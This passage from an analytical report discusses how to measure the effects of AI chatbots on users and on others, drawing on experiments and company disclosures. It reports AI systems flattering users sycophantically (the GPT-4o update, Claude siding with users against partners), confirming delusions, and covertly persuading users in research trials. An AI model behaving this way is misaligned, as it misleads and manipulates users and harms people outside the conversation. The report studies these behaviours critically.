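Rare events fall at the bottom of this table. If one user in 10,000 suffers some serious harm in a normal year and a new version raises the risk by a tenth, the rate becomes 1.1 in 10,000. For a yes-or-no outcome this rare, the SD is about 0.01, so the increase of 0.00001 is only 0.001 SD. Detecting it would require about 16 million people in each group, all followed for a year. Even then, one group would have roughly 1,600 cases and the other 1,760. Among 250 million users, the same increase would mean 2,500 extra cases a year.

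With 1.2 billion weekly users, OpenAI could fill both groups from less than 3% of them. But it lacks the outcome data, because other organizations hold the records of hospital admissions, exam results and tax returns. Most companies that adopt AI tools have too few users and also lack outcome data. A company with 200 employees that gives an AI tool to half of them can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and it doesn't know how its customers or former employees are faring.

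### Ads that users learn to ignore

Google's work on search ads shows that a company can find a slow effect if it has a reason to look for one. Showing more ads may bring in more money in a short test. But people who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, which Hohnhold and colleagues call ads blindness, and the lost revenue builds up over months.

Running the test for longer was not enough to isolate the slow change, which was small compared with the immediate effect of the extra ads. The immediate effect also drifted with the seasons and with other changes to Google's systems. The researchers therefore added a final period in which both groups saw the same ads again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people normally click 10 ads per 100 searches, and 12 when the page carries more ads. After three months, the test group clicks only 9.6, but part of the drop could be seasonal. Google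 then shows everyone the normal page. If the control group clicks 10 ads per 100 searches and the test group only 8, the difference must come from what the test group learned, because both groups now see the same page.

This design produces a result only after the test ends. To track the change during the test, the researchers picked a new random group each day from the people who normally saw the ordinary page, and showed them the extra ads for that day only. This group and the long-term test group saw the same page on the same day, so any difference between them measured what the long-term group had learned so far. Across ten changes to the ads system, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, following curves of a similar shape.

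Because of these results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove the learning, and suggest that showing fewer ads need not cost a business anything in the long run.

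The experiments tracked browser cookies instead of people, and users whose cookies survive for three months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues replied that ad quality reliably predicted what users learned, which a biased sample of cookies would not explain. A more serious limit is that Google measured clicks, which it already records and earns money from, so it was looking for a loss that it would bear itself.

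Facebook may have less reason to look for harm from its ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82% of ads increased time on the platform by only 6%. If ads annoy people without driving them away, the platform loses little by showing them and can't detect the annoyance from its usage figures.

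### Emotions in the news feed

Facebook's best-known experiment dealt with something closer to well-being. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a one-week test in January 2012 that changed which of their friends' posts 689,003 users saw. Some users' news feeds left out a share of the posts that contained positive words, and others left out a share of those with negative words. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the participants' own posts.

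People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, a fall of 0.1 percentage points, and slightly more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effects were 0.02 SD. The paper gives the smallest as 0.001 SD, but this is probably a misprint. Each group had about 155,000 people, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.01 SD reliably, but detecting 0.001 SD would take nearly 16 million per group. The paper's test statistic for that result also implies an effect of about 0.01 SD.

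Kramer and coauthors argued that even an effect of 0.001 SD was not negligible, because at Facebook's size in early 2013 it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions in status updates per day. The Society Pages objected that they defended tiny effects with raw numbers, without acknowledging how much a sample of 689,003 increases the chance of a significant result. The objection is fair, since almost any difference becomes statistically significant with enough people, but it doesn't make the effect false. Small effects on many people can matter if the outcome matters. Here the researchers measured word choice in status updates and didn't ask participants how they felt, and a week was too short to find out whether the effect would fade or build up. Rose's calculation, in which a small shift creates many severe cases, depends on a lasting shift in health itself.

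The experiment was also subject to interference, because participants' posts appeared in their friends' feeds and some of those friends may have been in the control groups. If moods do spread this way, the treatment partly affected the control groups as well, and changing everyone's feed would have a larger effect than the experiment measured.

The participants did not know they were in an experiment. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Two of its authors had worked on the study at Cornell University, which decided that the study fell outside its rules because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. After publication, Verma wrote for the journal, in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules for research on people. Verma was still concerned that the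 company may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* raised similar ethical concerns about the experiment, and observed Twitter users instead of manipulating what they saw. A company can avoid such criticism by not publishing its experiments, but then nobody outside learns the results.

### An update that passed its tests

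On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI reports that the new version's results on fixed questions generally looked good, and that users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before launch tracked sycophancy, and the company launched it because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

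User ratings helped cause the problem as well as hide it. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's reward signals, so training pushed it towards answers that people rate highly, and the A/B test then checked whether people rated its answers highly. OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to weaken the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

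Testing the update on ten times as many users would only have confirmed more precisely that people liked it. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its pre-launch checks and committing to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. Its account does not measure harm to users or the people around them, so the episode is evidence about the tests but not about the size of the damage. The fault was also obvious enough for the company to notice within three days. A gradual loss of skill, or a fall in well-being of 0.01 SD, would be much harder to spot.

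### Looking for harm in conversations

Developers can also search users' conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, which occurs when a conversation leads someone to believe false things, make judgements that don't reflect their values, or act against those values. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, they counted the conversation as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

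To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about 1 in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

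The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

Errors by the AI rater could make the figures too high or too low. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater that called every moderate case severe would meet it. The first filter also missed a little over a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user from one to the next or find out what happened afterwards.

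In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that picked model versions by their ratings could therefore favour such conversations unintentionally. These conversations also became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but note that the mix of people who give feedback may have changed.

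Some of the harm could fall on people outside the conversation, who may never have used Claude and have no chance to reply. In conversations where Claude had moderate or severe potential to distort reality, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling, and in many conversations about relationships it called partners toxic or narcissistic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. In some of these, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

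Anthropic used these findings to train its next models, and in a test that replayed difficult conversations, the rate of sycophancy about relationships halved from one model to the next. But the company acknowledged that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

### From a tiny rate to a large count

A rate well below 1% still produces a large number when it applies to enough people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who showed signs of a mental-health crisis or of strong attachment to the chatbot in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*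 converted these rates into counts, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

At the same rates, today's 1.2 billion users would include 840,000 people in the first row and 1.8 million in each of the others. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The same people may also appear week after week, so multiplying a weekly count by 52 would not give a yearly total. OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users and concerns their state of mind, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's 0.076%, which is a share of Claude conversations and concerns what the chatbot did.

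Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately. Suppose 500 users in a million are in crisis. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of everyone else would count 450 true cases and about 500 false ones. The estimated rate would be 0.095% when the true rate is 0.05%. OpenAI warned about this problem and said its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

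Even a perfect count would not measure ChatGPT's effect. People had psychotic episodes and planned suicide before chatbots existed, and some people in crisis now type those thoughts into a chatbot. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many of the same 800 million people would have been in crisis that week without ChatGPT. The table shows three hypothetical cases that fit OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning equally well.

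| In crisis without ChatGPT | In crisis with ChatGPT | Effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.2 million | 200,000 more |
| 1.2 million | 1.2 million | None |
| 1.4 million | 1.2 million | 200,000 fewer |

The count is still useful to a developer because it shows roughly how many people each week might be greatly affected by the quality of a reply. OpenAI estimated that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines in such conversations. How much users benefited from this change depends on how much the replies affected them.

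### Newer disclosures

Since then, OpenAI has published more about its product's behaviour than about its users' health. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gives no new estimate of how many users are in crisis.

OpenAI's first report on teenagers followed in October 2026. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures make it less likely that long sessions are typical, but an average can't rule out harm to the few who have them. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that nearly half of the teenagers shown a reminder to take a break paused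 or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures work, but many chats would have ended in that time anyway, so the figure on its own isn't evidence that the reminders have any effect. OpenAI could test this by withholding the reminder from a random half of users and comparing the outcome, which it already records.

Outsiders can test some of a product's behaviour. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, created more than a dozen test accounts and found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when a teenager's account discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that the alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough for the alerts to work. Such tests can expose a faulty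 safeguard, but they can't measure harm because they involve no real teenagers.

Researchers can learn more by matching usage records with an outcome. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) does this for depression, using an AI model to rate features of the conversations such as how much people disclosed and how readily ChatGPT agreed with them. This supplies the outcome that developers' records usually lack, but it leaves unclear whether the way people use a chatbot affects their depression or their depression affects how they use it. To find out, researchers need to assign chatbot use at random and then ask people how they are.

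## Randomised experiments with individual AI users

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to use or not use an AI tool, or to use different versions of it, and then measured things that developers rarely record, such as loneliness, political opinions or willingness to apologise. These trials estimate the effect of a person's own use, which is b in the equation for individual and total effects. The estimate depends on what the comparison group does instead.

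### Two weeks without AI

As chatbots spread, it gets harder to find people who have never used one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore took AI away from people who already used it, as economists had done with Facebook. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and another 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and participants answered surveys about their mood, work and social lives.

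Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also reported more frequent contact with people in person (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). The gap between the groups in how many people they dealt with each day widened during the trial. Zhao and colleagues detected no change in emotional state, general psychological well-being or time spent working.

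These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD for loneliness. For working time, it runs from a fall of 0.20 SD to a rise of 0.11 SD, so people may well have worked somewhat less or more without AI. The researchers chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD. With this much imprecision, an estimate for loneliness has to be about 0.09 SD or more to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant result would overstate it considerably.

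The participants were also a select group of AI users. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and Chrome as their main browser. Of 7,900 people screened, 2,895 said they would give up AI for $40 a week, and 1,250 qualified for an invitation. Someone whose job depends on a chatbot might want $500 a week, and so would not have been in the trial. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, which makes the result on loneliness more surprising. People who use a chatbot for company could respond quite differently.

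Participants reported their own loneliness and social contact, and they knew how long they had to go without AI. People who have just given something up for two weeks may expect to feel better, or guess that the researchers hope they will. Zhao and colleagues made the comparison group give up AI for a day to reduce this problem, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than two weeks. Among those who finished the trial, 81% of the 14-day group complied fully, against 92% of the one-day group, so complete abstinence might have had a larger effect. The researchers could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but they relied on participants to report whether they used another assistant on their phones.

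#### Who dropped out

The 14-day group earned an $80 bonus for complying and the one-day group earned $5.71, which may be why 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. If the one-day dropouts had become 0.4 SD less lonely than those who stayed, and the 14-day dropouts were no different from the rest of their group, dropout alone would create an apparent effect of 0.10 SD. A difference of 0.4 SD would be large, so dropout could explain part of the result but probably not all of it. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after giving more weight to people who resembled the dropouts, but this method can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded.

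Two weeks after the trial, 442 of the 625 participants answered another survey, again with more missing from the one-day group (34%) than from the 14-day group (24%). The 14-day group was still less lonely, now by 0.16 SD, and felt more competent and more in control of their lives. They also said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared show no significant difference between the groups in messages or time. The lasting fall in loneliness may be real, perhaps because people kept up contacts they had renewed, but it is based on fewer people than the main result, and the ChatGPT records do not clearly support it.

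### The friend who is no longer asked

At the end of the trial, the 14-day group described how their social lives had changed. In about 42% of answers people reported improvement, and in another 42% little or no change. In 19% they said they had sought more contact with others, and in 9% that they had more free time or fewer distractions. In about 8% they mentioned asking other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas.

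Giving up AI had a larger effect on loneliness among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but the effect did not vary with how long people said they used AI each day. This fits better with a gradual change of habit, in which people stop turning to each other for small favours, than with the simplest explanation, that AI takes up time people would otherwise spend together. If lost time were the cause, the heaviest users should have gained most from giving AI up.

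If so, part of the harm falls on someone who made no decision about AI. A father whose daughter used to ring him for recipes gets fewer calls once she asks ChatGPT instead. He may not use a chatbot himself, and he has no way of knowing why she rings less. His loss is an externality, whereas the daughter's own loneliness is an internality if she overlooks it.

Suppose everyone uses AI, it replaces one such request per person each week, and both people in a conversation benefit equally. Each person then loses two conversations a week, one they would have started and one somebody else would have started with them. A person who gives up AI while everyone else keeps using it regains only the first. If such conversations accounted for the whole 0.10 SD effect in the trial, the total effect on a country would be 0.20 SD.

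However, the two people may not benefit equally. An accountant whose colleagues keep asking how to format a spreadsheet may be delighted that they now ask a chatbot, which frees up time for other things. Zhao and colleagues can't tell whether the spillover is a harm or a benefit, because they surveyed the people who gave up AI but not the people those participants turned to.

### Changing people's minds

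AI has a much larger effect on political opinions than on loneliness, at least straight after a conversation that people agreed to have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

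| Who argued for the policy | Preparation | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice; typically 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
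| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, partly against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI | Instructions to supply information | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

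In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed against canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers detected no effect of either the AI or the human persuaders on a new donation decision. An earlier study by Hackenburg and others, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with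 Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Still, the AI's remaining 1.9-point effect is notable for one short conversation months earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase it.

#### When nobody has asked for an argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) studied persuasion among people who use chatbots for everyday tasks such as planning meals. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

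Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the groups were of equal size, a simple comparison between two groups could reliably detect only effects of about 0.12 SD or larger. Adjusting for people's initial views makes a trial more precise, but 0.034 SD is probably still too small to distinguish from no effect.

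A small average can also conceal a larger effect on a few people. If the topic came up for only one participant in ten, an average shift of 0.034 SD would mean a shift of 0.34 SD among those who discussed it, about as much as in the open conversation. The covert method might therefore work well in the few conversations where the topic comes up. The average is still the better measure of the risk to an election, as long as real covert persuasion also happens only when users raise the topic. A developer could make its chatbot raise the topic, but users would then be more likely to notice the persuasion.

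#### Why so little shows in elections

A message changes someone's mind only if that person receives it and then accepts it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for both steps when they compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, they estimated that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. One might expect a much larger saving, since AI can produce arguments for almost nothing. Simon concludes that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

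*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success at persuasion in experiments has not carried over to real politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT also seem to have reached few people. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

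The election results are weak evidence because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The experiments also tested conversations with AI, not advertisements made with it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared conversations with AI models to standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people, and found the models more persuasive.

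Tadepalli's better evidence comes from a campaign in which a chatbot texted voters and only 1.7% replied. At that rate, a campaign that texts a million voters gets 17,000 replies. Even if everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points, as people did right after talking to an AI in the experiments, the average across the million would move by 0.22 points. If 14% of the effect lasted, as it did in the September survey, 0.03 points of that shift would remain by the following year.

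This arithmetic applies to campaigns that have to seek people out. Many people now choose to ask chatbots about politics, so a developer whose chatbot leaned one way would already have their attention. Kalla's trial is the closest test of that situation. Its results make it less likely that covert arguments on a single policy have a large effect over two months, but they are weaker evidence about a slant across many topics over several years.

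### Advice that takes the user's side

Users who ask a chatbot for advice about a quarrel want its opinion, so getting their attention is not an obstacle. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who is in the wrong. When the vote went against the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

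Two experiments tested how sycophantic AI replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants read about a conflict, imagined themselves in it and read either a sycophantic or a critical reply. In the second, 800 participants each chatted for eight rounds about a real conflict of their own with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

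After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends. The differences were larger in the experiment with imagined conflicts, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. In both experiments, participants thought the sycophantic replies were better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. As with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, users' ratings would favour the sycophantic version, and they would not include the views of the person still waiting for an apology.

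Straight after one conversation, the researchers asked people what they intended to do, and people do not always do what they intend. The researchers also heard only one side of each real conflict. Some people may have owed no apology, and for them it was not a mistake to become more confident and less willing to apologise.

### What people would otherwise have done

Cheng and colleagues compared two versions of AI, so their result is about which version is better. Tappin, who co-authored the study of expert persuaders, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that to learn whether sycophantic AI harms people, researchers have to compare it with what people would do without it. He notes that in one experiment the critical AI was instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People with marital troubles are more likely to confide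 in a friend than in someone so critical, and the friend may be more sycophantic than any chatbot. The finding that AI approves of people's actions more than humans do also comes from comparisons with Reddit users and advice columnists, not with people's own friends.

The choice of comparison can reverse the sign of the result. In the live experiment, participants rated how right they had been at about 4.2 on average after talking to the critical AI and 5.2 after talking to the sycophantic one. The ratings in the second column of this table are invented.

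| What the person would have done without AI | Rating afterwards | Effect of the sycophantic AI | Effect of the critical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked strangers on the internet | 4.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Thought it over alone | 4.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rung a loyal friend | 5.5 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

The difference between the two versions is 1.0 in every row. A developer needs this figure to choose how its chatbot should behave, and the case for the less sycophantic version is the same whichever row applies. But if the last row describes most users, the spread of sycophantic AI has made people slightly less sure of themselves, and more of them may be apologising than before.

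In studies of loneliness, the measured effect of a chatbot depends on what it is compared with. Tappin describes an experiment in which 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger, while watching YouTube or sitting alone did not reduce it. In a longer trial at the University of British Columbia, nearly 300 first-year students spent two weeks either texting another student they did not know, chatting with an AI companion or writing one sentence a day in a journal. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports that only those who texted a person became less lonely, and that the AI companion did no better than the journal. A chatbot may therefore help a lonely student in the short run if it replaces YouTube, but the student loses out if it replaces texting a classmate.

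In experiments that Tappin reviews, people who used ChatGPT to research crime rates and vaccine safety were better informed afterwards than people who did no research, and about as well informed as people who searched the internet. Comparisons with reading expert-written material gave mixed results. Most of these experiments used versions of ChatGPT that are now a year or two old, and newer versions may do better.

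The deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues largely avoids Tappin's objection, because participants chose for themselves what to do without AI. On average, they ended up slightly less lonely. But a two-week break may differ from a life without AI. Someone who knows that ChatGPT will be back in two weeks can put off a difficult report, which leaves more time for friends than if they had to write it without AI. A permanent loss would also give people time to find other tools, some of which involve no more human contact than a chatbot does.

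Blocking 36 services at once makes the trial a test of AI assistants in general. If it had blocked only ChatGPT, people would often have switched to Gemini or Claude, and might have ended up just as lonely as before. OpenAI, like every other developer, could therefore truthfully say that removing its product would change little, even if AI assistants as a group were making people lonelier.

### From a trial to a country

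Multiplying a trial's result by the number of people who use AI gives only a rough estimate of the national effect. Suppose that a quarter of America's 250 million adults use chatbots daily, that their loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and that anyone more than 2 SD above the average counts as severely lonely. If giving up AI lowered every daily user's score by 0.10 SD, there would be about 300,000 fewer severely lonely people. The confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.19 SD gives a range of roughly 30,000 to 530,000.

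That range accounts only for chance differences between the groups. It assumes that all daily users would respond like people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, that everyone would respond equally, and that an effect measured over two weeks would last. The last assumption can matter a lot. In the persuasion experiments, a forecast based on the first day would have been almost seven times too high ten months later.

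Shifts in individuals' views may also cancel out nationally. In Kalla's trial, the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. If the country were evenly split and both sides moved equally, national support would not change. If a chatbot argued for the same side with everyone and had the same effect on each person, it could move national support among its users by the full 1 percentage point.

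The effect of switching to AI also depends on what rivals do, and in the experiments only one side of the argument had an AI. If two parties both replace their canvassers with equally persuasive AI, each may gain no advantage over the other, even though each would correctly conclude from a trial that switching wins votes. The developers that sell to both could still gain influence, as Hackenburg and colleagues warn, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

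Most importantly, a trial of individuals doesn't change AI use among the people around them, so comparing the two groups misses how that use affects participants. Zhao and colleagues removed AI from a few hundred people scattered across the United States, but those people's friends and colleagues could keep using it. Tappin notes that once nearly everyone uses AI, the friend you would have called may be busy with a chatbot. A participant who gives up AI then has fewer people to turn to than in a country without it, and the trial understates how much company people have lost. If AI instead saves those friends an hour a day, they may have more time to talk, and the trial overstates the loss.

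## Experiments that measure effects on other people

To find out how a product affects the people around its users, researchers have to vary how many people use it. They can do this by first choosing at random what share of people in each town will get the product, and then choosing at random which people those will be. This is called two-stage randomisation, or a randomised saturation design (Liu, 2026, *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*).

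In the invented country from the start of this report, a = 50, b = +2 and c = −5. In towns where half of the people have the product, users average 49.5 and non-users 47.5. In towns without it, everyone averages 50. The individual effect is the difference between users and non-users in the same towns, +2. The spillover at half adoption is the difference between those non-users and people in towns without the product, −2.5. Towns where everyone has the product average 47, so the total effect is −3.

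### Jobs found and jobs lost

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design to study job-search help in France. Earlier trials had found that jobseekers who got such help were more likely to find work, but they may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers. The programme was for people under 30 with at least two years of higher education who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker, and the government paid an agency in full only if the participant found a lasting job and kept it for six months.

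The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible jobseekers. They then randomly chose which individuals would receive an offer. Eight months later, a government survey asked whether they had a stable job, meaning a permanent one or a contract of at least six months. The table covers the 11,806 people who had not reported having a job at the start. In areas without the programme, 37.6% of them had found stable work.

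| Comparison | Difference in share with a stable job | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People offered help, against neighbours not offered it | +2.5 points | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| Those neighbours, against people in areas without the programme | −2.1 points | −4.6 to 0.4 |
| People offered help, against people in areas without the programme | +0.3 points | −1.9 to 2.5 |

An ordinary trial would have reported the first row. Judging by the other two rows, most of that advantage arose because the neighbours did worse, although the intervals are wide.

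Only 43% of the people offered help took it up, so the effects on participants were larger than the average effects on everyone offered it. A comparison with their untreated neighbours suggests 57 extra stable jobs per 1,000 participants. But the programme left those neighbours with 21 fewer per 1,000, so participants gained only 36 compared with jobseekers in areas without the programme. There were about 2,300 untreated jobseekers for every 1,000 participants, so 48 of them missed out on a job. On these figures, the programme caused a net loss of 12 jobs per 1,000 participants, but Crépon and colleagues warn against taking this loss too seriously because the margin of error easily includes zero. The participants' advantage in stable jobs had also disappeared within a year.

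The harm to others was greatest where jobs were scarce. In areas with high unemployment during the 2008 recession, people offered help did 6.6 points better than their neighbours, but the neighbours did 7.7 points worse than people in areas without the programme. An ordinary trial comparing neighbours would have found the programme most effective in these areas, even though the people offered help were no better off than they would have been without it.

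#### What 235 areas could not settle

Even a trial of this size could not settle whether the spillover grows with the share of people treated. Between the 25% and 75% areas, the estimated losses to neighbours rise from 1.2 points to 2.6 and then 3.9, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the spillover really grows. The most direct measure of the total effect compares areas that offered help to everyone with areas that offered it to nobody. The estimated gain is 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so a modest benefit from offering help to everyone is still possible. The spillover was clear among men but not among women, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

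The survey missed some of the people who may have lost out, because eligible graduates made up on average only 19% of the young jobseekers looking for the same kind of work. Someone without a degree who lost a job to a participant was not in the study. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* version (2013) keeps the same design. A trial of an AI tool for writing job applications could likewise count jobs taken from other applicants as a benefit.

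### A chatbot in a Chinese hospital

The closest thing to a two-stage trial of an AI assistant took place in a public hospital in Sichuan in June and early July 2025. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly chose 117 of the 179 doctors who saw outpatients there during the trial. Half of the adult appointments booked online with those doctors came with a link to a medical chatbot, which patients could consult before the visit. Patients of the other 62 doctors got no link.

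Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had a link, so the implied effects among users are a 27-point drop in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests.

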